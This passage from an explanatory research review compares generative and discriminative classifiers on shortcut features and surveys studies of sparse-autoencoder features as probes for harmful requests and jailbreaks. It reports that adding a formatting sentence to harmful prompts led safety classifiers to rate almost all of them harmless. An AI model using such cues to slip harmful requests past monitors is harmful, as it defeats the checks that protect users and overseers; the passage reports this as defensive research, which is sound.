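Li, Kumar and Pathak examined this in a toy problem with two labels, +1 and −1. A genuine feature varies around the label with standard deviation σ. A shortcut equals B times the label in 90% of examples and −B times it in the rest, and more than a thousand other features are pure noise. Their generative method was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points. For independent features, LDA's weights approach

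weight = (difference between the class averages) / (variance within a class)

When σ is 0.15, the genuine feature's weight is 2/0.15², or about 89. The shortcut's class averages are 0.8B and −0.8B and its variance is 0.36B², so its weight is 4.4/B. Multiplied by the shortcut's value, this weight contributes 4.4 regardless of B, compared with about 89 from the genuine feature. In the experiment, LDA put almost no weight on the shortcut with as few as 16 training examples. Logistic regression, the discriminative method, relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples.

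Raising σ to 0.6 lowered the genuine feature's typical contribution to 5.6, not far above the shortcut's 4.4. LDA then did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary examples and examples where the shortcut misleads. Generative classifiers therefore favour consistent cues, which are not always the genuine ones. This matters for detecting deception, where the known genuine cues are weak and inconsistent.

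The only text test used CivilComments, a corpus of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The worst-group column gives a classifier's lowest accuracy on any group of comments, such as toxic comments about Black people.

| Classifier | In-domain | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, ordinary training | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Discriminative, classes sampled equally | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Generative | 79.8% | 61.4% |
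| Generative model's network, trained to predict the label | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The same, also trained to predict the text | 91.7% | 35.4% |

The last two rows show that the gain came from predicting the text separately for each label, not from the network's design or from learning to predict text alone. But the 25.7-point gap overstates the benefit, because that network did poorly on the worst group as a discriminative classifier. The gain over the usual choice was 8.1 points, and in-domain accuracy fell by 10.8 points. On a mix of new comments resembling the worst group and new comments resembling the training corpus, the generative classifier would be more accurate overall only if more than 57% resembled the worst group.

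Li, Kumar and Pathak trained all these models from scratch, so the results don't show whether a generative classifier would beat a fine-tuned pretrained one. They also measured a shift in the mix of comments, not a shift to a separately collected corpus. The method for identifying native languages used a large pretrained model, but nobody compared it with a discriminative version of the same model.

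### Features from inside a language model

A pretrained language model's activations mix many concepts together. Sparse autoencoders, which HypotheSAEs applied to embeddings of whole passages, can also break these activations down into features. Each feature is a direction in activation space that ideally matches a single concept. A classifier that used only a few features might ignore accidental differences between corpora.

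In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an informal 2024 report from Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests about biological weapons and found some evidence that sparse features transfer better than a model's raw activity. On test prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in other ways, the classifier using sparse features had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one using raw activity. However, the raw-activity classifier did slightly better on the "human" test set. The researchers had also trained their autoencoder on extra biology text, and they asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

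In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test on 113 classification datasets. They fed each text to the language model Gemma 2 9B and recorded the model's internal activity at the last token. For the sparse classifiers, they picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then trained logistic regression on those features. The baselines used the raw activity.

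In eight of the datasets, the test texts differed from the training texts. Some were in another language, some had altered names, and some replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Sparse features often transferred worse than plain logistic regression, and they gave no consistent advantage when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these findings as "substantially more negative" than the team's earlier ones.

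Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in prompts, then tested them on different datasets and on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply. A linear classifier using the language model's raw internal activity had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. A classifier using about 20 sparse features classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on the new ones.

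An autoencoder discards information that a classifier may need on new prompts. Smith and colleagues trained a linear classifier on an autoencoder's reconstruction of a network's activity instead of the activity itself. This lowered the classifier's AUC by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, so an in-domain test would hardly have revealed the loss.

The Anthropic result need not contradict the others. Bricken and colleagues used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues mainly used the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the first approach, sparse features beat the baseline on 19.6% of datasets instead of 2.2%. That figure fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use the whole text by learning which tokens to attend to. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, agrees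 that the choice of baseline matters but warns against attributing all the disagreement to it, because the studies also differed in their features and classifiers.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear classifiers and sparse autoencoders both fail on new combinations of concepts. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that sparse features transferred better than the original embeddings in image models, so the poor results for text may not hold for all types of data.

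### Why a readable feature can be unstable

Kantamneni and colleagues studied a feature described as "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, its AUC was 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The description was reasonable for English text, but a reader would expect the feature to cover the same idea in other languages.

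Other features keep responding but have the wrong relation to the label. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished machine-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82. It responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, and the machine-written texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. Smith and colleagues found a feature for question marks that separated harmless prompts from harmful ones because only the harmless set contained questions.

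Bricken and colleagues found a feature for academic formatting, such as a requested word count, that predicted "harmless". When a sentence about formatting was added to 300 harmful prompts, classifiers using either sparse features or raw activity rated almost all of them as harmless. Yet removing the feature lowered accuracy on several test sets. Those sets all contained the false cue, which made the feature look useful.

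Sparse features helped the researchers notice these problems. Smith and colleagues removed the false cues from their data before comparing the classifiers, which probably helped the linear classifier too. But Kantamneni and colleagues could also find the punctuation cue without an autoencoder, by checking which tokens in a large text collection most activated an ordinary linear classifier.

Marks, commenting on the DeepMind results, argues that even a perfect autoencoder might not improve transfer. Marks sees the experiments as a test of a more general hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. This is close to the claim that abstracted features transfer better, and the results count against that claim as a general rule. A set of clean concepts can include question marks as easily as violence, and training picks whichever concepts predict the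 label. The theorem about sparse rules doesn't support the claim here, because it applies only when the features in use behave the same way in both corpora.

Marks considers it fairer to let people use their understanding to choose which features to keep. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, using a language model to rank eight features by relevance. Dropping the lowest-ranked features raised AUC on new texts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, which recovered only a small part of the lost AUC. Marks had earlier helped remove gender features from a profession classifier, but notes that simply deleting gendered words also works well on that task.
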